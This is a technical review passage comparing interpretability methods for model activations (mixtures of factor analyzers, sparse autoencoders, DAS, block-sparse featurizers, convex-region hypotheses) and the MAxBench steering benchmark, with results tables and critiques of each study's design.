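- **PCA, SAEs and MFA** divide activations into parts without using the variable. A further method, desiderata-based masking (DBM), then learns from labelled pairs of prompts which parts to swap.
- **DBM alone** applies the same selection to individual neurons.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** uses the labelled pairs to learn the directions themselves, so it can construct a linear subspace for the variable.

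For MFA, the parts are the identity of the most likely region and the coordinates within it. The table shows accuracy in each method's best layer. The column for swapping the whole activation comes from Mueller and colleagues, and the other columns come from Shafran and colleagues.

| Model and variable | Whole activation | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 62% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 69.7% | 84.2% |
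| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56% | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 57% | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA position | 77% | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 62% | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57% | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 53% | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
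| Llama-3.1-8B, MCQA position | 68% | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

On the city attributes, MFA beat PCA and SAEs by 4 to 16 points and DBM in five of six cases. It matched DAS on continents, even though its regions were fitted without labels. On MCQA, it beat the SAEs but trailed DBM, and it trailed DAS by 12 and 21 points. It also scored only about 3 points higher than swapping the whole activation without isolating the position.

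Small differences in the table mean little, because Mueller and colleagues originally reported slightly different scores for the baselines, including 83% for DAS on continents in Llama and 81% for PCA on MCQA in Gemma. With those scores, each baseline would beat MFA in a comparison that MFA wins in the table.

The SAEs in this comparison were existing ones trained on general text, whereas Shafran and colleagues fitted new, much smaller mixtures to the benchmark's own training data. They used 25 or 50 regions for cities and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best combination of region count and loading count. The MCQA training set has only about 300 questions, so each region there can represent very few of them. The results therefore don't show how well the large mixtures would localize these variables.

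Choosing the best layer also hides some weak results. For countries in Gemma, MFA did worse than the SAEs in every layer from 6 to 12, and scored only 41% in layer 8. For continents, MFA's scores dipped in the middle layers of both models but stayed high in late layers, where the scores of SAEs and DBM declined.

### Centroids, local offsets and a single region

To test which part of MFA encodes the variables, Shafran and colleagues swapped only the centroids in Gemma. The results for cities hardly changed, at 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. On MCQA, accuracy fell from 80% to 39%. They conclude that a city's attributes mostly determine which region its activation falls in, while the position of an answer also depends on differences within regions.

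In a second comparison, however, a single factor analyzer, with one centroid and as many loadings as each region of the mixture, matched MFA on the city tasks. So either separate regions without local offsets or one region with local offsets was enough for these variables. Presumably the centroids lie close to a low-dimensional flat subspace, which a single analyzer can capture. The city results therefore give no reason to prefer clusters to an affine subspace.

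On MCQA, the single analyzer scored 35% on both models, compared with 80% and 71% for MFA. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that more complex variables need local regions. But the single analyzer had only 25 or 50 directions to choose from, while MFA had between 2,500 and 12,500 across its regions.

The results from linear methods suggest that the number of directions matters more than the regions. PCA, which has no regions, scored 78% on Gemma and 74% on Llama. DAS reached 92% on both models with one 16-dimensional linear subspace. A single set of directions can therefore encode the answer's position across the whole activation space, even if it is hard to find without supervision.

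### Steering towards a centroid

For steering, Shafran and colleagues used the region's centroid as a destination, moving the activation part of the way there, and its loadings as vectors. Adding a local offset gives

h′ = h + Wv

where v sets the amount of each loading. In the film region, moving towards the centroid promoted names of genres such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". Adding single loadings promoted narrower groups, such as words for fantasy and adventure, for television, or for detective and spy stories.

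The main steering experiment tested only centroids. Shafran and colleagues used 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE features for each layer. They tried 15 strengths for each intervention and generated eight continuations of "I think that" at each strength. GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the intended concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of these ratings at the best strength, so it was low if either rating was low.

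They compared MFA with four alternatives. Three added a vector to the activation in the usual way: an SAE feature, a difference-in-means vector, or a vector from ReFT-r1, a method that trains a single direction on labelled examples so that adding it produces text about the concept. The fourth was prompting, where they put a sentence introducing the concept before "I think that".

Centroids beat both SAE features and difference in means in most settings. The median score was about twice as high on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. Larger mixtures didn't consistently steer better than smaller ones. ReFT-r1 and prompting did better than all the unsupervised methods, so someone who already knows which concept to produce is better off using one of them than searching for a region.

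MFA's advantage came from expressing the concept more strongly, though its outputs were somewhat less fluent. On Gemma, its average fluency was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for SAEs. The gap was smaller on Llama.

The methods were also scored on different concepts. MFA's were descriptions of each region's typical contexts, and the SAEs' were descriptions from Neuronpedia. The difference-in-means vectors also used the SAE descriptions, while ReFT-r1 had its own list of 500 concepts. If MFA's descriptions were more accurate or easier to turn into text, it would score higher even with an equally good intervention. Using the same concepts for every method would make the comparison fairer.

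### Moving towards a point or adding a vector

The two interventions account for much of the result. In an appendix, Shafran and colleagues report applying both interventions to 100 centroids from the largest mixture and 100 SAE features, in layer 18 of Gemma. The table shows the average final scores.

| | Moving towards it | Adding it |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroid | 0.240 | 0.124 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.195 |

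SAE features did better than centroids when both were added as vectors, so the advantage of centroids depends on moving activations towards them instead. The change of intervention alone doesn't explain the advantage, because moving towards an SAE feature didn't help. With each method's better intervention, MFA led by only 0.045. The scores for each method had a spread of about 0.2, so a gap of this size between two samples of 100 could be due to chance.

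Shafran and colleagues conclude that centroids mainly encode an absolute position. There is a simpler explanation for why adding them works badly. Suppose every activation has 10 as its first coordinate, and the second coordinate is positive if a concept is present. Starting from h = (10, −1), with the concept's centroid at μ = (10, 1):

- adding the centroid gives (20, 0), which doubles the shared coordinate
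- moving halfway towards the centroid gives (10, 0)
- adding half of the difference between (10, 1) and a centroid without the concept, (10, −1), also gives (10, 0)

This is the same kind of shared component that may have distorted the removal tests on RoBERTa. Subtracting the average of all activations from the centroid first would remove it and turn the centroid into a kind of difference in means. Shafran and colleagues didn't test that version. Their difference-in-means vectors came from different concepts and from short generated texts, so those results don't show how the adjusted centroid would perform.

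The reverse test also has a weakness, because an SAE feature is a direction with no natural endpoint and the result of moving towards it depends on the length the analyst chooses. Centroids and SAE features can also have very different lengths, yet the experiment added both with the same range of strengths. Many of those strengths may have been too large for the centroids unless the researchers rescaled them first.

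Moving an activation towards a centroid, h′ = h + α(μ − h), also adds a vector, but the vector depends on the starting activation. This removes part of the original activation while adding the concept, which may explain both the stronger expression and the lower fluency. Appapogu and colleagues later moved activations towards sampled points for every method they tested. On Gemma-3-1B, MFA scored 1.40 out of 2, higher than SAEs (0.99) but lower than affine subspaces fitted to each concept (1.54 to 1.59).

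## Several concepts in one activation: choosing a cluster or adding vectors

MFA assigns each activation to one region, or to a few when the assignment is uncertain. But an activation usually carries several concepts. A patch of a photograph may show something red, striped, distant and in shadow. Its activation can be represented as the sum of four concept vectors, while a clustering has to assign the whole combination to one cluster.

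### Ten directions or 1,024 clusters

Suppose a layer encodes ten independent yes-or-no concepts by adding a vector for each one that is present. Ten vectors are enough to describe every activation. But there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a clustering that separates them all needs up to 1,024 clusters. With 20 concepts, it can need over a million. The clustering also needs examples of every combination, whereas a vector for "red" learned from buses can also apply to dresses.

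This count matters for methods that divide activation space into cells, such as k-means and Gaussian mixtures. It doesn't affect concept activation regions, because each concept has its own region and the regions can overlap. An analyst who knew which subspace held each concept could instead run ten separate clusterings, with only 20 centroids in total. Real concepts are also rarely independent, so many combinations never occur.

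Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, prove a geometric version of the objection. They consider methods that approximate each activation by a weighted average of landmark points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. K-means is the extreme case, which puts all the weight on one landmark.

Suppose every activation is the sum of a weekday vector and a colour vector, which lie in perpendicular subspaces. Suppose also that every colour vector has length at least δ, and that every landmark lies within ε of some actual sum. Then each landmark is at least δ − ε away from every weekday vector, because its component in the colour subspace is at least that long and weekday vectors have no component there. The landmarks therefore represent combinations such as "Monday and red" or "Wednesday and blue", but never Monday alone. Averaging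 these two landmarks mixes both the days and the colours.

The proof rules out reading a single concept from a single landmark, but several landmarks together still contain the information. If the Monday landmarks and the Wednesday landmarks cover the same colours equally, subtracting the average of one group from the average of the other cancels the colours and leaves the difference between the two days. This is a difference in means again, and somebody has to label the landmarks first.

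### A circle cut into pieces

A dictionary of directions has trouble with concepts that have internal structure. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports an automatic search with SAEs that found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday, with adding days corresponding to rotation around the circle.

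If u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1, day number j sits at

cos(2πj/7) u + sin(2πj/7) v

Two directions are therefore enough for the whole circle if their strengths can be negative. Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, so they would also need entries for −u and −v, and most days would use two entries at once. An SAE can instead give each day its own entry and use only one at a time. SAEs are trained to use few entries per activation, which favours this split.

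Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape. In capture, a small fixed group of entries spans the subspace that contains it. In shattering, different entries cover different parts of the shape and rarely overlap. In dilution, many entries overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape. On artificial data made by adding four known shapes at a time, capture worked best when the SAE could use about four entries per activation. With fewer entries, the shapes were shattered, and with many more, they were diluted.

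Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts including weekdays, years, colours and temperatures, they picked the most useful entries one by one and measured how much of the concept's variation the group explained. This share kept rising until the group had many more entries than the concept had dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. For years, most SAEs had some entries that responded to a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. For weekdays, entries specialized in individual days.

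Bhalla and colleagues then tried to reassemble the pieces by clustering the SAE's entries instead of the activations. Grouping entries whose vectors point in similar directions didn't work, because the entries for Monday and Thursday may point in quite different directions. They got better results by grouping entries that were active together, or excluded one another, more than their overall frequencies would predict. This comparison covered only three entries for each of three concepts. On a full SAE, the procedure recovered temperatures, colours and political bias as separate groups, and found a new group about uncertainty in scientific measurements. They nevertheless describe the procedure as an unreliable workaround.

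Researchers disagree about whether the weekdays form a continuous circle. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations step by step from one day's centroid to the next and found that the model's answers changed smoothly. However, a network's output probabilities change continuously along any path, so this doesn't show that the points in between represent anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests the question on tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in a weekday. For each excerpt, it replaces the final day with each of the seven days and keeps the preceding text the same. The seven activations show how far the preceding text shifts all the days together. Such a shift could place an activation between two days without giving it an intermediate meaning.

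The paper favours separate spokes over a ring. If that is right, one SAE entry per day is a reasonable description, and weekdays are a poor example of a concept that SAEs break up. Years and colours, which vary more gradually, would be better examples.

### What an SAE shares with k-means

SAEs add vectors, but they also make a choice, since each activation uses only some of the entries. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, use this to connect SAEs with k-means. They study SAEs that keep the K entries with the highest scores, where entry i has the score

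wi·h + bi

If K = 1, the SAE keeps only the entry with the highest score, just as k-means picks the nearest centroid, which is the one with the highest linear score. The SAE's regions are therefore like k-means cells, except that training can adjust each region's size through bi. With a larger K, there is one region for every possible set of K entries.

SAEs generalize k-means in the sense that they apply an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) within each region, so their reconstruction varies with the activation instead of always being the centroid.

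Budd and colleagues then ask what the best reconstruction would be if each region could have an affine map of its own. They fix the regions and charge a price λ for every number used to describe an activation. The best map for region i is

G(h) = μi + Σℓ [ξℓ·(h − μi)] ξℓ

where μi is the average activation in the region and the vectors ξℓ are its main directions of variation, found by PCA. A direction is worth keeping if the variance along it exceeds λ. For example, if the variances are 5, 2 and 0.3 and λ = 1, the region keeps two directions. The result is k-means with a local PCA in each cell, which is close to what MFA does with its centroids and loadings.

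For the same regions, an SAE can't be more accurate than this, because the theorem covers the SAE's maps too. Budd and colleagues illustrated the result with 100 points drawn from three clusters in a plane. The SAE had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with one local direction per cluster.

The condition that the regions are the same matters because an SAE with 100 vectors and two active entries can have 4,950 regions. Giving each region a centroid and two directions would take 14,850 vectors. The local coordinates also have no common meaning across regions, since the first direction in one is unrelated to the first direction in another. An SAE gives up some accuracy to reuse the same vectors in every region. This is worthwhile if concepts recur across regions, as "red" does for buses and dresses.

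### Choosing blocks and adding them

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, combine the two approaches. They start from the hypothesis that an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional manifolds,

h = m1 + m2 + … + ms

where each m is a point on a different manifold. One manifold might be the weekday circle and another a surface of colours. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight line from the origin. Two questions then arise for each activation: which manifolds are present, and where on each of them the activation lies.

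Their block-sparse featurizers answer both questions by grouping the dictionary's directions into blocks of b directions. An activation can use only a few blocks, but within each block it can use any combination of the directions, with positive or negative strengths. The weekday circle fits into one block with two directions. The norm of a block's vector of strengths shows how strongly the concept is present, and the individual strengths show which version of it. As with MFA's loadings, rotating the directions within a block changes nothing, so only the subspace they span has meaning.

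Fel and colleagues derive this scheme from a simple probability model. Each block is switched on with probability π, and its strengths are then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the most probable description of an activation is the one that minimizes

½ (squared reconstruction error) + λ × (number of active blocks)

with λ = σ² log[(volume of the ball) × (1 − π)/π]. Blocks that are rarely present therefore cost more to use. Blocks with more directions generally do too, so extra directions have to earn their place by reducing the error.

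Finding the exact minimum is too slow in practice. The paper proposes three approximations:

- **The vanilla version** computes all the strengths in one pass and keeps the k blocks with the greatest length.
- **The Grassmannian version** does the same but makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to read and reconstruct the activation.
- **The group lasso version** shortens every block by a learned threshold and removes those that reach zero. With a threshold of 2, the strengths (3, 4), which have length 5, become (1.8, 2.4), while (1, 1) disappears.

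### A test with known parts

To check whether these methods find the right parts, Fel and colleagues built artificial activations from 128 known factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half the factors were line segments, and the rest were curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. They made each activation by adding points from four randomly chosen factors, with no noise.

For each factor, they found the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence. They measured R², the share of the variation in the factor's contribution that this block alone could reconstruct. For the SAE, they allowed as many of the best-fitting directions as the factor had dimensions. They also tested SMixAE, an autoencoder whose units each have several dimensions. A method given the true subspaces would score 0.99.

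| Method | Average R² | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three block-sparse methods | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| SAE | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

MFA did worst because it assumes that each activation came from a single region. Suppose one factor contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1). If MFA has one region for each contribution, with no local variation, it can only take a weighted average of the two, because its responsibilities add up to 1. The closest it can get is (0.5, 0.5). An even split means that the two regions are equally likely to have produced the activation, not that both concepts are present.

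Fel and colleagues repaired MFA by keeping its learned subspaces but choosing several for each activation and fitting their contributions jointly. In some cases they also trained the result a little further. The score rose to 0.88, which suggests that the problem was mostly how MFA combined its subspaces, not the subspaces themselves. However, the repaired version no longer follows MFA's probability model. SMixAE improved when they allowed negative strengths and chose the strongest blocks separately for each activation.

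The test strongly favours methods that add vectors. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four factors out of 128, and the training set contained 300,000 activations, so at least 97% of the combinations never appeared. No clustering method could learn a region for each combination. Because the data were made by adding vectors, the results show what follows if real activations are sums of many independent parts, but not whether they are. We expect MFA would do much better on data made by drawing each activation from a single region.

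### Description length on DINOv3

A real network has no known factors to recover, so Fel and colleagues compared methods by how compactly they describe its activations. They used the final layer of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to record which blocks are active, their strengths, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary itself. Recording the error exactly would waste bits, so they first measured how much they could distort the activations before performance on vision tasks suffered. Classification and segmentation worked almost as well with 80% of the variance kept, while depth estimation required about 90%.

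Blocks save bits because one label stands for several directions. In a dictionary of 8,192 blocks with three directions each, recording which 16 blocks are active takes about 164 bits. If the same 24,576 directions were independent, recording which 48 were active would take about 497 bits.

At 20% distortion, the Grassmannian version needed fewer bits than an SAE for every dictionary size and number of active blocks. The best block size was between two and four directions and fell as the dictionary grew. Even when blocks could use up to 16 dimensions, they effectively used about three on average.

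Two details weaken the comparison. First, each test fixed the number of units and the number of active units, so a code with three directions per block had three times as many directions and active strengths as the SAE it was compared with. The description length accounts for these extra numbers, but an SAE of equal size would be a closer comparison. Second, the best block size for the vanilla version ranged from one to three. A block size of one is a dictionary of directions, so blocks didn't help in every setting. Fel and colleagues regard the general advantage of blocks as more reliable than any particular size.

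Blocks also recover some familiar structure. In InceptionV1, an early image network, researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves at certain angles, and later found SAE entries that divide the angles more finely. A single block stayed active at every angle and traced a closed loop as a curve turned through 360 degrees, the kind of shape that a dictionary of directions splits into several entries.

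In DINOv3, one block varied with the amount of sunlight on computer-generated objects and another with the amount of shadow, whatever the object was. But the researchers found these two by searching thousands of blocks for ones that varied with the lighting, and they checked them on the same series of images. Blocks were also better than single SAE entries at detecting ImageNet classes, but the researchers fitted the best direction inside a block for each class, while an SAE entry has only one direction.

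### Do activations add?

The design of language models gives some reason to expect an activation to be a sum of concept vectors. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and this total is the activation that most interpretability methods study. But these outputs come from the network's components, and one component's output may depend on a combination of concepts.

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific test. It estimates the directions in which activations near a given activation h vary. If h is a sum of concept vectors that can each be stronger or weaker, then activations can vary along each of these vectors, so h is itself a combination of the directions of variation. On a circle around the origin, activations can vary only along the circle, which is perpendicular to h. Projecting h onto the directions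 of variation should therefore keep its linear part and remove its circular part.

This worked in a small network trained simultaneously to add modulo 53 and to reconstruct a list of numbers. The network used circles to do the addition. After the projection, reconstruction was almost perfect and accuracy on addition fell to chance. Keeping only the removed part had roughly the opposite effect.

Mackey and colleagues then tested three language models with a tool that reads likely words from an activation. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the linear part alone was easier to read than the full activation in five of six sets of tests and equally easy in the sixth. In OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, the linear part also gave equal or better readings on tests involving several languages, typing errors, associations and poetry. On arithmetic, however, the removed part alone gave better readings than the full activation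 in OLMo, and either part alone gave worse readings in LLaMA.

These results suggest that most of the readable content can vary in strength, which counts against representing a concept as a single fixed point. They are weaker evidence that concepts add together in an activation. If every activation carried only one concept, at varying strength, the activations for each concept would lie on a line through the origin and still pass the test. The reading tool is also linear, so it may miss content with a different structure.

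Interventions give more direct evidence. In the localization benchmark, DAS could usually swap an answer's position without carrying over the answer itself. So at least some variables can change while others stay the same, as we would expect if their contributions add.

Reconstruction results are mixed. On the artificial sums, MFA explained only about 47% of the total variance. Bhalla and colleagues report about 55% for an MFA on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 84–96% for their SAEs. But the large mixtures that Shafran and colleagues trained were competitive with SAEs. Their 32,000 regions should have been far too few if those activations were sums of as many unrelated parts as the artificial ones. Real activations may contain one or two dominant concepts and several weaker ones, or concepts that usually occur in the same combinations.

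Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language or video poorly if applied directly, because the structure there may be hierarchical or unfold over time. Their evidence for blocks comes from image models, while most of the evidence for MFA comes from language models, so no single study shows which suits real activations better.

### Sums of convex regions

Representing concepts as regions is compatible with adding them together. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that activations in vision transformers are sums of points from several convex regions. They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, because the Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. Each point in a region is a weighted average of the landmarks at that region's corners. The activation for an image patch might be the sum of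 a point near "rabbit" in the region for animals, one near "brown" in the region for colours, and one near "fluffy" in the region for textures.

This answers the counting objection, because ten yes-or-no concepts need only 20 landmarks, two in each of ten groups, instead of 1,024 clusters. Steering would also be more precise, because moving an activation towards "brown" within the colour group would leave the animal and the texture unchanged, whereas moving it to an ordinary centroid would overwrite them.

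The argument for the hypothesis comes from attention, through which image patches exchange information. An attention head computes a vector for each patch and returns a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Its output therefore lies in the convex region that the vectors enclose. An attention layer applies a linear transformation to each head's output, which keeps the regions convex, and adds the results. The layer's output is therefore a sum of points from convex regions, one from each head.

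The hypothesis goes further than this proof. It requires a fixed set of landmarks for all images, but the vectors that a head averages come from the image itself, so the corners of the regions change from one image to the next. A layer's activations also include the outputs of other components, which need not be weighted averages.

Fel and colleagues report three signs of this geometry in the last layer of DINOv2. They describe these signs as evidence compatible with the geometry, not as proof of it.

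The straight line between two patches' activations quickly leaves the area where real activations lie. A path that hops between neighbouring activations stays close to that area, but it passes through real activations by design. The straight line's departure is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and so should contain the line. The line can still leave the area of real activations if different patches use different groups of landmarks, or if real activations fill only a small part of the sum.

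They also found that weighted averages of only ten landmarks per image reconstructed the patches at least as well as an SAE with 32,000 entries. However, they fitted the landmarks to each image separately, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all images. The patches of a single image vary in only a few dimensions, so other methods fitted to each image would probably do well too. The test also used a single group of landmarks, so it is evidence for convex regions but not for adding them.

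Finally, the landmarks formed blocks whose members tended to be active together. Fel and colleagues interpret these blocks as the separate groups that the hypothesis predicts. But if patches of fur use one block and patches of grass use another, each patch uses only one block, just as it would belong to only one cluster. Evidence of addition would have to show that the same patch regularly uses several blocks at once.

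Even if the hypothesis is true, we may not be able to tell from one layer's activations which regions produced them. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles, one pointing up and the other down, but it is also the sum of three line segments. Activations that fill a hexagon could therefore come from two concepts with three landmarks each or from three concepts with two landmarks each. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at the attention weights and at earlier layers, where the parts may still be separate.

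## Steering with directions, subspaces, Gaussian regions and curves: MAxBench

Researchers have mostly chosen their own concepts and interventions to test the methods above, so the scores are hard to compare. Appapogu and colleagues built MAxBench to test steering with directions, subspaces, Gaussian regions and curves in the same way. It is the broadest common test of these shapes, covering ten methods, six concepts and four language models.

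### Concepts with many values

A binary concept such as refusal has two states, and one direction is often enough to move a model between them. "Animals" is a multinomial concept, meaning it has many values, such as lions and owls, which fall into categories such as mammals and birds. A vector that made every answer mention dogs would pass a test designed for binary concepts, because every answer would mention an animal, but it would represent only a tiny part of the concept.

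MAxBench therefore tests for two properties. A representation is exclusive if it captures only the target concept, and complete if it covers the concept's whole range. Steering with any point in an exclusive shape for "animals" should produce text about animals, and steering with points from across a complete shape should produce text about many different animals. Exclusivity is analogous to precision, and completeness to recall.

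The concepts are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. For each value of a concept, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end with it, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." The researchers removed the last word and recorded the activation just before it, where the model should be about to name the country. The most likely next token from the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, matched the intended animal in only 47% of sentences and the intended plant in 40%, compared with 64–82% for the three larger models.

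In practice, nobody has examples of every animal, so MAxBench fitted each shape to ten incomplete versions of the data. For concepts with categories, five versions left out a whole category and five left out individual values at random. For days and years, all ten left out values at random.

### Recovering a shape and sampling from it

The table lists the ten methods.

| Method | Shape | How it finds the shape | Data |
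|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Direction | Subtracts the average without the concept from the average with it | Labelled examples with and without the concept |
| ReFT-r1 | Direction | Trains one direction to detect and produce the concept | Labelled examples with and without the concept |
| Pairwise difference in means | Affine subspace | Finds the main directions among the differences between the values' centroids | Labelled examples of the concept |
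| Linear probe | Affine subspace | Finds the main directions in the weights of a classifier that tells the values apart | Labelled examples of the concept |
| Schatten probe | Affine subspace | Does the same, with a penalty that favours fewer directions | Labelled examples of the concept |
| PCA | Affine subspace | Finds the directions in which the concept's activations vary most | Unlabelled examples of the concept |
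| Factor analysis | Affine subspace | Separates shared variation from noise in each dimension | Unlabelled examples of the concept |
| SAE | Set of directions | Picks the entries that best indicate the concept | General text, with labels only for picking entries |
| MFA | Gaussian region | Picks one region out of 9,000 | General text, with labels only for picking the region |
| Spline fitting | Curve | Draws a smooth curve through the values' centroids | Labelled examples of an ordered concept |

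All five affine methods use the concept's average activation as the offset b, so they differ only in the directions L. The single directions and the SAE have no offset.

To sample from an affine subspace, the researchers draw a list of random coordinates z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and compute

p = Lz + b

While the model answers an ordinary instruction unrelated to the concept, they then move its activation part of the way to p, as Shafran and colleagues did with centroids. They make the move smaller as the answer gets longer, which helps the model return to the instruction. Each test yields 150 answers, 30 for each of five instructions.

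MAxBench chooses σ from ten candidates so that as many samples as possible have a realistic length. Even the smallest candidate equals the length of the shortest recorded activation, so the samples may lie much further from the centroid than real examples of the concept do.

### Four scores

Another language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2. The concept score is 2 if the answer mentions the concept in its usual sense, 1 if a related word appears in another sense (such as "Jaguar" for the car), and 0 otherwise. The other two ratings measure fluency and whether the answer attempts the instruction.

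The concept score is used to measure exclusivity, but it only reflects whether the concept is present. An answer about lions in Kenya would score 2 for animals even if the intervention had also introduced the reference to Kenya.

Completeness has its own measure, the diversity score. Let pᵢ be the share of all mentions that belong to value i. The normalized entropy is

D = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log Z

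where Z is the number of possible values, or 150 if nobody knows that number. D is 0 if every mention is of the same value and 1 if the mentions are spread evenly over Z values. The diversity score adds the D for individual values to the D for categories, so it also ranges from 0 to 2. Days and years have no categories, so their score is twice the D for individual values.

If the answers mention only Monday and Tuesday, equally often, D is log 2 / log 7 ≈ 0.36 and the diversity score is about 0.71. Mentioning all 30 animals in the dataset equally often would give 0.68 for the animals and 0.92 for the categories, or 1.60 in total, so a score of about 1.5 is close to the score for equal mentions. But the measure ignores how many answers mention the concept. Three mentions of animals from different categories in 150 answers would score 0.78.

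The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the concept, fluency, instruction and diversity scores:

4 / (1/C + 1/F + 1/I + 1/D)

where D now stands for the full diversity score. With C = 0.5 and the other three at 1.5, the result is 1.0, while the ordinary average is 1.25.

### Results on four models

The table gives the average MAxBench score over the concepts. For the affine subspaces, it shows the range across the five methods.

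| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| MFA | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Affine subspaces | 1.54–1.59 | 1.22–1.26 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.35–1.45 |
| Random variation around the centroid | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

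Affine subspaces beat single directions on every model. They outscored the difference in means by about 0.5 on Gemma-3-1B and Qwen but by only about 0.1 on Llama, where the affine scores had a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. The five affine methods performed about equally well.

Appapogu and colleagues report that affine subspaces steer more reliably and cover more of the concept, but the evidence for better coverage is weaker. On Gemma-3-1B, the concept score rose from 0.63 for the difference in means to 1.50–1.64 for affine subspaces, while diversity rose only from 1.42 to 1.49–1.55. On Llama, diversity was 1.39 for the difference in means and 1.37–1.47 for affine subspaces.

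Counts of animals missing from the training data are also mixed. Affine subspaces produced more of these animals than the difference in means did on Gemma-3-1B (60–72 compared with 41) and Qwen (31–34 compared with 21), but fewer on Gemma-3-27B (29–35 compared with 43) and Llama (22–26 compared with 29).

For prompting, the researchers told the model to make the concept the central subject of its answer and gave it three examples. Prompting worked badly on Gemma-3-1B, which often failed to mention the concept, but it had the highest average score on each of the larger models. Its main weakness was category diversity, which on Llama was 0.62, compared with 0.69–0.76 for affine subspaces. Prompting is therefore better for someone who only wants text about animals. The steering scores are mainly useful as evidence about how the model represents animals.

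As a control, the researchers fitted the same kinds of shape to a list of unrelated nouns, such as "door", "chair" and "apple". On Gemma-3-1B and Llama, the control scored low and improved as the shape gained dimensions, as expected for words with no shared structure. On Gemma-3-27B, and with some methods on Qwen, some real concepts scored below the control. The methods may have missed the structure of those concepts, or the concepts may have a shape that MAxBench doesn't include. Such common nouns may also appear in many answers without steering, which would raise the control's score.

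### What the offset carries

Unlike single directions, affine subspaces can have several dimensions and have an offset. The number of dimensions made little difference. On Gemma-3-1B, scores stayed roughly level as the number of directions rose from one to 16, with slight gains for some concepts.

The offset mattered much more. When the researchers set b to zero, so that they sampled around the origin instead of the concept's centroid, scores fell on all four models. They also tried keeping the centroid but replacing the learned directions with random variation in every dimension. On Gemma-3-1B, this scored 1.39, well above both single directions and not far below the affine subspaces. They conclude that much of the advantage of affine subspaces comes from the offset rather than the choice of directions.

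A three-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the first coordinate is 10 for all activations, the second is 4 for animals and 0 for everything else, and the third is 3 for dogs and −3 for eagles. The animals' centroid is (10, 4, 0), and the direction in which they differ from one another is (0, 0, 1). With the offset, the subspace consists of the points (10, 4, q), which all have the animal coordinate. Without it, the points are (0, 0, q). Now start from a neutral activation, (10, 0, 0):

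- moving halfway to (10, 4, 3) gives (10, 2, 1.5)
- moving halfway to (0, 0, 3) gives (5, 0, 1.5)

The second result isn't an animal at all, and it has also lost half of the coordinate that all activations share.

The location of a concept thus carries information that its internal directions leave out, including what its values have in common. The affine methods learn their directions only from examples of the concept. For the concept of animals, those directions describe how animals differ from each other, and only the offset specifies that they are animals, so removing the offset was bound to hurt performance.

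This result doesn't show that directions can't represent what animals have in common. In the example, the difference in means between animals and other things is (0, 4, 0), and adding it to the neutral activation gives (10, 4, 0), the animals' centroid. Appapogu and colleagues tried adding single vectors in this way, but the answers were often limited to a few values of the concept, so they instead moved activations towards sampled points for every method.

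That choice probably puts single directions at a disadvantage. Their samples are random multiples of a vector, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so half are negative and point away from the concept. SAE entries have the same problem. A fairer test would draw only positive multiples and add them to an average activation.

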